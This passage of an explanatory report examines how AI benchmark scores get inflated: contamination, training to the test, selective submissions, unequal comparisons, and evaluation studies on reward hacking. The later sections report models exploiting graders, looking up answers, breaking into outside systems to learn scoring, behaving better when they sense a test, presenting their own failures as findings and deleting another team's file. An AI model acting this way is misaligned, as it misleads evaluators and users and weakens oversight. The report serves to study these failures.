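| **A is honest** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 45 |
| **A games** | A gets 45, B gets 30 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A does better to be honest if it is sure B will be honest (50 rather than 45), and to game if it is sure B will game (40 rather than 30). They can therefore both game and get 40 each, even though both would prefer to be honest and get 50 each. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is confident the other will.

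A doesn't have to be certain that B will game. Let p be the probability that A gives to it. A's expected payoffs are

honest: 50(1 − p) + 30p = 50 − 20p

gaming: 45(1 − p) + 40p = 45 − 5p

Gaming has the higher expected payoff once p is above 1/3. Trusting that everyone will be honest is harder in a market with more developers. If ten rivals each had an independent 10% chance of gaming, the chance that at least one would game would be about 65%.

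The numbers are invented, but they show why the penalty for gaming matters. If the loss of reputation were less than 10, each developer would do best to game the benchmark, whatever its rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If outside testers could expose both developers when both gamed, each would lose the 15 and end up with only 25. A would then do better to stay honest and get 30, so honesty would be the best choice whatever its rival did.

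### What works against gaming

An inflated benchmark score will bring a developer only a brief gain if buyers try a new model and drop it when it disappoints them. Demirer and colleagues report that the most-used model on OpenRouter usually kept its lead for only a few months in 2025. The ten most-used models in December had held only 20% of the market four months earlier. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) found that buyers adopt new models quickly and that usage then settles within weeks.

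However, rapid turnover doesn't prove that buyers are catching inflated scores, because usage would also shift quickly if they simply chased the latest high score. Most firms that use several models send more than 90% of their work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remainder as experimentation, which could help a buyer discover that a score was misleading. IT之家 reports that companies are no longer satisfied with standardized scores and want to know which model suits their own work.

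Independent testers can repeat a developer's tests or try the model on new tasks, but they often lack the necessary scripts or access. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for replicating the results. Outsiders can also rarely inspect the inside of a commercial model, which makes a thorough audit difficult.

A developer caught gaming a benchmark may lose its reputation, but it is unclear how much harm this does. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who admitted that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". They also observe that growing awareness of benchmarks' flaws does not seem to have made companies less keen to advertise with them. If customers assume that every developer inflates its scores, as in the case where both developers game the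 benchmark, exposure may do little damage to any one of them.

Developers also need accurate tests for their own decisions. A team that fools itself with inflated scores may keep a training method that doesn't work. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes how one company built an internal benchmark for its AI coding features. In a single study, the company measured how three features affected programmers' time on a task and how programmers felt about using them. Its leaders wanted to know whether training models and building AI features improved profits, and they could not have learned this from a flattering but inaccurate test. Internal tests seem to be common among people who work with AI. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which examines how practitioners use benchmarks, counts 33 references to internal benchmarks and 34 to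 external ones.

The need for accurate internal tests discourages self-deception more than gaming. A developer can keep one set of tests for its engineers and advertise the results of another, and Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that launch announcements reflect all of developers' internal tests. Accurate internal tests could even make deliberate gaming easier, since a developer could use them to measure the gap between its public scores and its model's real ability.

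## What counts as gaming, and how to tell it from improvement

Gaming means raising a benchmark score by more than the model has improved at the capability people take the score to show. It is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer can do it without meaning to. It also depends on how people interpret the score. Training a model on thousands of Python bugs is fair if the developer claims only that the model can fix Python bugs, but the score would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of programming ability in general.

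One way to apply the definition is to compare the model's gain on the benchmark with its gain on fresh tasks of the kind the reader cares about:

carry-over = gain on fresh tasks ÷ gain on the benchmark

The model in the earlier example of partial proxy failure, which gained 20 points on a benchmark and 12 on a fresh test, has a carry-over of 0.6. A value near 1 suggests real improvement, and a value near 0 suggests gaming. The comparison is only fair if the two sets of tasks are about equally hard and the model isn't close to the maximum score on either. Outsiders seldom have suitable fresh tasks, so they usually have to rely on less direct signs.

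### Four hard cases

People prepare for exams by practising on similar tasks, and the same kind of practice often makes a model better. Training a model on competition mathematics is legitimate if the model also improves at mathematics it has never practised. Practice becomes gaming when the model mostly learns the features of one test, such as its usual question types or answer format. Narrow practice is also legitimate if the developer's claim about the model is equally narrow.

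Tuning a harness can change a score a great deal. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that the developers of SWE-agent, a harness, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. If customers get the same harness, this is a real improvement in the product and can fairly be advertised as one. The score is misleading if the harness exists only for the benchmark, or if readers credit the model with a gain that any rival could have had from the same software.

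More computation also buys higher scores, because a model can reason for longer or try a task several times. Suppose a model solves a programming task on 30% of its tries. If it makes eight independent tries, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

A programmer whose own tests can pick out the working answer gets close to a 94% success rate, at eight times the cost. Someone asking for legal advice usually has no such test, so they can't tell which of the eight answers is right. Spending more is therefore legitimate if the developer publishes the cost with the score and users could pick out the right answer by the same method.

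Publishing only the best of many runs is the hardest of the four to defend. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the model's average score, and users get no benefit from those extra points. The developer could instead publish the average and spread of all ten runs. Choosing the best of ten different models is more reasonable, since some may be better than others, but the winner's score will still be partly due to luck. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen model again and publishing only the second result.

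All four practices can be harmless if the reader knows about them. Disclosure can keep people from overinterpreting a score, though it doesn't make the score more accurate.

### Contamination

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from much of the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmarks and their solutions. Training on a problem may help a model solve it even if the model can't recall the answer.

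The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. In each task, a model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code to fix the bug. The model succeeds if its code passes tests that it can't see. Developers came to report scores on the benchmark routinely in launch announcements, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped doing so and advised other developers to stop.

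OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular name for a new function, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

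The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's solution or exact details of the problem statement. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem and the solution, including line numbers, from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

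The two faults made each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model can pass only by guessing the name or by having seen the solution. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, the model correctly gave the version of the software that introduced an option the task did not mention.

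These numbers are large compared with the progress the benchmark was supposed to measure. About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, so even if all the others are sound, an excellent programmer with no inside knowledge might score little more than 84%. The best published score had risen six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were worth 6.2 points. Recall could therefore have been enough to produce a gain of that size. This doesn't show that contamination did produce it, because a model may sometimes guess a function name correctly and earlier models may have remembered solutions too.

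OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported signs of memorization on the benchmark in footnotes to their launch announcements.

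The clearest signs of contamination are that a model recites details it could only have got from the test or its solution, or passes a task that leaves out necessary information. Failure to recite such details is much weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because training can leave it with a useful hint that it can't reproduce word for word. Neither sign shows whether the contamination was deliberate. In this case it would have been hard to avoid, because the tasks came from popular open-source projects that many developers use for training anyway.

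### Training to the test task

Language models make it easy to train for a benchmark's task, because a developer can show one a few sample questions and have it generate thousands more of the same kind. A model trained on this synthetic data may learn a real skill, but it may also learn the topics and traps that recur in the benchmark, which are of little use elsewhere.

Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. This finds copied questions but misses reworded or translated ones. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. It matched the scores of GPT-4, then the leading model, on several benchmarks, and the usual checks would not have detected the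 contamination.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues did this deliberately, to show it was possible. But they also found reworded questions from a coding benchmark in a training set that other people had produced with OpenAI's models. A model that writes synthetic data may have seen the benchmark, and can pass on versions of its questions to a developer who has never looked at them. A reworded test question is on the border between contamination and training to the test task. The distinction matters little to someone reading the score, because in both cases the model has practised on something very close to the test.

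One possible sign of gaming is that a model does much better on test items that resemble its training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least familiar items on two coding benchmarks. Gaming may not explain the whole of such a gap, because common kinds of problem are often easier as well as more familiar.

A better check is to give every model the same practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 70. If both score 84 after training on the same practice tasks, A's lead came from practice that B had not had. If A scores 90 and B scores 80, practice doesn't explain the lead. The researchers found that much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones trained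 with similar compute disappeared in this comparison. They argue that training on the test task makes models hard to compare because developers do different amounts of it, but they don't regard it as misconduct.

The main drawback is that the check requires training the models. Anyone can train open models, but outsiders can train commercial ones only if the developer allows it, and even then the developer may limit how they do so.

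### Selective submission

Developers can exploit luck by submitting many versions of a model to an evaluator and disclosing only the best result. The most prominent case involves Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena or LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a handful of developers could privately test several variants there and choose which scores to make public. It identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

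Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, the best of them would have received a flattering score. Suppose that each has a true rating of 1,300 and that the luck of the votes shifts each measured rating by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would leave an error of roughly that size. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then

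expected highest rating = true rating + c × standard deviation

where c depends only on the number of variants. It is 0 for one variant, 0.85 for three, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. The average of the 27 ratings should be close to 1,300, but the highest should be about 1,320.

This is not a rare stroke of luck. Any one variant has a 93.3% chance of ending up less than 15 points above its true rating. The chance that at least one of the 27 does better than that is

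1 − 0.933²⁷ ≈ 85%

A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against an equally good rival. This small advantage can change the order of closely matched models. A developer that submits a single model gets no such advantage on average. More votes reduce the effect slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many votes.

In practice, variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them brings some real improvement. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured ratings will have a standard deviation of about 14, and the highest will be about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead reflects real quality and the rest is luck, for the same reason that extreme scores shrink in regressional proxy failure. The evaluator could remove the part due to luck by discarding the old votes and ranking the chosen variant only on new ones.

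Singh, Nan and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies received different scores, and other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that it was not treating developers unfairly if some chose to submit more models than others. This reply addresses favouritism better than it addresses the statistical objection, because the best of 27 scores is still inflated even if every developer can submit 27 models.

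A second way to be selective is to test one model and release another, as Meta also did with Llama 4. Meta's announcement gave a rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. The version people could download was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model had been customized to appeal to voters.

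Noise of the size in the example could hardly explain a fall of 30 places. More likely, Meta had tuned the experimental version to win votes. LMArena's published samples show long, chatty answers full of emoji. If visitors liked those answers, the high score accurately measured what they preferred. But it was a poor guide to the model that developers could download, and many readers would have assumed it described that model.

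The telltale sign of gaming is a score that falls when someone tests the public version on fresh votes or questions. Readers can also look for a qualifier such as "experimental" next to the model's name. The number of private attempts is much harder for outsiders to find, so evaluators would need to publish it.

### Unequal test conditions

Scores that appear side by side may come from quite different tests. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models and published coding results. On a benchmark called DeepSWE, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie warns that these figures do not come from a single controlled experiment.

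Each company had tested its own new model and taken at least some of its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google and Meta say so in their notes on method, and both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table contains four consecutive scores on another coding benchmark that exactly match four in Anthropic's table. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the test was the same. But a company may run its new model with the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, while its rivals' scores come from older runs or runs at lower settings.

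A reader can spot unequal conditions when one model has very different scores on the same benchmark. The September tables contained several examples:

| Model and benchmark | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Claude Opus 5 cannot have scored both 27% and 50% under the same conditions. The companies may have used different benchmark versions, tools, or limits on time and computation.

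The table is weaker evidence that anyone chose the conditions to make a rival look bad. Meta's figures for its rivals were lower than Anthropic's on the first benchmark but much higher on the second. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, although the lead was 7.3 points in one table and 3.6 in the other. The scores may therefore still be useful for comparing models within one column, but they are close to meaningless when compared across columns.

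Evaluators can avoid much of this by running every model themselves. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed results that the benchmark's organizers had produced by running the current models through one small harness, because the developers had not reported the scores themselves. A common harness may still suit some models better than others, and it has to stay the same over time. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so an apparent improvement around that date could have come from those changes.

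The fairest test conditions for a buyer are probably the ones the buyer would use. A company that will run every model through its own software learns most from a common harness, while one that will buy a developer's complete coding product should compare complete products.

### Models that exploit the grader

A model can also pass a benchmark by satisfying its grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that this can arise in reinforcement learning when a training task highly rewards a solution the developer did not intend. The model may then use similar shortcuts during evaluation.

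This differs from the other routes because the developer may not know about it. The score is still inflated, so it counts as gaming under a definition that doesn't depend on intent. A developer that gains a competitive advantage from an inflated score also has less reason to investigate how its model got it.

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes how a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to attempt this kind of exploitation on eight popular benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% or very close to it on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth. The researchers blamed poor isolation, meaning that the agent could reach or influence parts of the system that determined its score.

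The Berkeley audit shows that an agent could get very high scores without having any of the ability being tested. The team had designed its agent to cheat, so the audit doesn't show that any developer's published score came from cheating. To find out how often ordinary models cheat, researchers have to examine what the models did during a test.

#### How often models cheat

Dreadnode, a security company, did this for 22 models from seven developers (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). It gave each model the same 23 hacking puzzles, which required breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden string of text. The models had internet access. An AI judge and a separate program both checked every transcript for signs of cheating, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

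Under the baseline instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the puzzles honestly. Of about 210 passes in 506 attempts, about 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others searched the test's own systems for the answer. All but one of the 22 models cheated at least once, and the worst-affected model's pass rate was up to five times its honest rate.

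"Cheating" is a slightly harsh word for some of this, because the baseline instructions did not forbid searching the web. A security professional who found a published solution to a real problem would probably use it. But people read the score as a measure of hacking ability, and looking up the answer to a puzzle doesn't show much of that. The honest figure may also slightly understate ability, because some models that took a shortcut might have solved the puzzle properly if the shortcut had been unavailable.

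Dreadnode then repeated the test with instructions not to cheat. Under the strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. (These figures include failed attempts, unlike the 37.1%.) Eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter instructions, so an evaluator can't rely on instructions alone.

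Cheating rates vary widely between tests. The Decoder reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when Britain's AI Security Institute gave them hacking tasks with clear rules. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models office-like tasks with natural opportunities to take shortcuts, found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Differences in tools, rules and definitions probably account for much of this variation, so the rate on one test is weak evidence of the rate on another.

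In an extreme case, cheating can leave evaluators unable to measure a model at all. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes one such case, in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. METR measures the length of task a model can handle by how long the task would take a person. The Decoder reports the result as either 11 hours or far more, presumably depending on whether the cheated runs count as successes. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation in July 2026 broke into an outside company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

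#### How evaluators catch it

The final score can be the same whether a model gamed the benchmark or improved, so the evidence of gaming is in the record of what the model did. People can read these records, but one long task may produce hundreds of steps. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect cheating on programming problems. An AI judge identified cheating very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests of the finished program improved detection only slightly.

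Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. AISI, the British institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. A model's written reasoning is more revealing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presented as legitimate problem-solving.

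Evaluators can also plant a shortcut in a test and record whether a model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such shortcuts to a well-known benchmark of coding and computer tasks, so a program can identify cheating without a judge having to interpret the model's behaviour. The method only catches models that use the planted shortcuts, so a low rate of detected cheating doesn't rule out cheating by other means.

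### Lower cheating rates in the newest models

The newest models from some developers cheat far less. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

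Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Opus 5. Google's models also improved sharply, from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models. xAI's Grok 4.7 still cheated in 50.9% of runs.

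Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, although the exact order near the top is uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests and keeps the test items private, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason not to offend them.

The results don't directly measure how much cheating inflates benchmark scores, because Gray Swan's definition includes causing harm on the way to a goal as well as exploiting a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model might avoid that kind of harm and still take shortcuts on a coding benchmark.

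A model might also behave better because it recognizes that its behaviour is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) studied this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

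The experiment was tentative. It took a couple of days and made the comparison in a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than its predecessor without the added line, so at least some of the improvement seems real. But a low cheating rate on what looks like an honesty test may not hold on an ordinary capability benchmark, so evaluators still need to check the transcripts behind a high score.

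## How much gaming distorts what scores say

People who distrust benchmark scores may mean that the scores are too high, that they rank models in the wrong order, or that the progress they show isn't real. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

A score is inflated if it includes points that the model would not get on fresh tasks of the same kind. Any inflation makes a score too high, but it makes a ranking wrong only if the weaker model's score is inflated more than the stronger model's, by more than the gap in their abilities. If A would score 70 on fresh tasks and B would score 66, B ranks first only if its score is inflated by over 4 points more than A's. If inflation grows over time, rising scores overstate progress by the amount it grew.

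Testing a single model on a fresh test can settle the first claim. The second requires testing several rival models on it, and the third requires either testing old and new models on it or finding evidence of progress from outside benchmarks.

### Fresh questions of the same kind

In the best-known retest, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new versions of two image recognition benchmarks in 2019, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, and measured how far existing systems' accuracy on the new images differed from their published accuracy. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) cite this retest in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* as evidence that rankings of image systems carry over surprisingly well to new data, though they note that accuracy itself is often sensitive to small changes in the test.

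The retest inspired a similar one for language models, based on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the problems without help from AI, and the researchers kept them private.

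A lower score on the new problems shows inflation only if those problems are no harder than the old ones, so the researchers checked this in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two early language models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

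Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, according to the final version of the paper, from November 2024. The maximum drop was 13% in the first version, from May. *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, a 2026 guide to reading benchmarks, still quotes the earlier figure.

Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse, and Zhang, Da and colleagues concluded that many of these models' GSM8K scores came mainly from gaming. This fits Campbell's law, since a little-known developer may depend heavily on its leaderboard position.

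Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger score drops on new problems, but that likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops. Models with inflated scores still had real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have avoided inflated scores because their developers were more careful about contamination, or because strong models can solve new problems whatever was in their training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of inflation, and Mistral is unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination. But a model that can solve nearly every school arithmetic problem also has almost no room for its score to be inflated, so the result is weak evidence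 about the same developers' scores on harder tests.

A retest can also exaggerate how inflated the original scores were if the new questions aren't comparable to the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Apple reported that models did much worse on arithmetic problems with an added detail meant to be irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which repeated the test with 2026 models, found that some of these details could reasonably have affected the answer. Without those problems, the drop was far smaller.

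### Giving every model the same practice

Testing a model on fresh questions in the same style can show whether it memorized the old ones, but not whether it was trained for the test task. A model that has practised on thousands of similar arithmetic problems will do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k, even if it is no better at mathematics in general.

The check that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed, giving every model the same practice before the test, addresses this problem. They applied it to 56 base models, which are models that have not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

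accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

Before fine-tuning, θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

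Models trained with more computation kept their lead after heavy practice, and computation predicted scores even better than before, so the practice did not make all models look alike. The researchers also gave the practice material to copies of the older models only. These copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the unpractised originals, an advantage much like the one newer models had before. The advantage disappeared when both groups then got the same practice.

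Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when each model's answer was the option it rated most probable as a continuation of the question. When the same questions listed four lettered options, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorizing the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem mainly to have become better at multiple-choice tests.

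These results support the claim that some progress was illusory. Once models had equal practice, the improvement since November 2023 in what they achieved for a given amount of computation was about one-sixth as large. But this finding covers only progress at a fixed amount of computation. Developers were also using more computation, which did make models better, and they had learned to train smaller models with the same amount. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but costs much more to run.

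The study also found misleading rankings. Qwen 1.5 models scored clearly higher than Llama 2 and Pythia models that had used the same amount of computation, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal practice, all three families performed about equally well for the computation they had used.

#### Two successors

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how far two benchmarks agree on the order of the models with Kendall's τ:

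τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Equal practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of 0.55 before practice and 0.84 after it, so much of their earlier disagreement probably came from unequal preparation.

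Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16 points depending on which training set it practised on. They therefore replaced the training set with reinforcement learning on the benchmark. Each model first practises on one question with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without their answers, and training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. To check that this did not just fit models to particular questions, they trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

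Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher than the base model's, but this lead almost vanished after all the models had equal practice. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model and stayed ahead.

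However, the base model is released without this practice, so the released fine-tuned versions are still better at these problems. The result mainly undermines the claim that fine-tuning gave them new reasoning ability.

### Can rankings survive when scores don't?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote both of the earlier equal-practice studies, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He considers them fundamentally broken but thinks they have driven progress anyway, because a researcher choosing between two methods needs to know which is better, not exactly how good each one is. If inflation affects both scores about equally, the researcher will keep the better method, and the field will advance even though every published score is too high.

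This account fits ImageNet well. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt cite evidence that models ranked similarly on ImageNet and other image benchmarks, and that the rankings held after major changes to the data. ImageNet came with its own training images, so competitors trained their models on much the same data. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so score inflation can vary more between models.

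Equal practice can restore agreement between rankings, but it doesn't show buyers how a commercial model performs as sold. It is also uncertain whether the result holds for the leading commercial systems, because the largest model in the 61-model study had 14 billion parameters. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend their method for choosing a model to adapt, and accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model that is ready to use.

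There may also be no single correct ranking of the best commercial models. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. A programmer and a mathematician could reasonably rank these models differently even if nobody had inflated any score.

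Hardt's argument therefore seems stronger for large differences between models than for small ones. A much better model is likely to score higher despite some inflation. But Akhtar and colleagues found that on about half of the benchmarks they studied, the top models' scores were too close to separate statistically, so the order of those models was unreliable regardless of gaming.

### A tie on benchmarks and a 17-point gap at work

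Epoch AI, the research group that runs this index, has also tested models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand, giving GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, although the two roughly tied on the index.

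A month earlier, their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both scored 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). This means that each model's work met, on average, 65% of the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, so the score doesn't mean that either model could do 65% of the job.

Gaming could explain the November gap if it inflated GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores more than Fable 5.2's. Hong and colleagues list training to the benchmark as one reason scores can exceed usefulness. But they point out that most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, so a gap could appear without any gaming.

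The October results illustrate this second explanation. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark of questions with fixed answers would hardly test for this kind of mistake, so two models could score the same on it and still differ greatly in judgement.

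OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did better on a different set of work-like tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Astra came first overall, though it was weak at software engineering. The benchmark was only a few weeks old, so developers had had little time to prepare for it. Astra's result therefore makes it less likely that its high scores elsewhere were mostly inflation, and suggests that the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

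Chance may also have contributed. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Suppose the November round had as many, and that the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap would be

25 ÷ √11 ≈ 7.5 points

A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by luck. But if the standard deviation were 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and a 17-point gap could plausibly be due to luck.

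A better test would give both models fresh tasks like those in the index's benchmarks. Gaming would be the likely explanation if GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell much further than Fable 5.2's, but if neither model's scores fell, the gap would more likely come from what the benchmarks leave out. No such comparison appears to exist. For now, the benchmarks' narrow coverage is the best-supported explanation, though chance may have played a part, and there is no direct evidence of gaming.

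### Errors in the test

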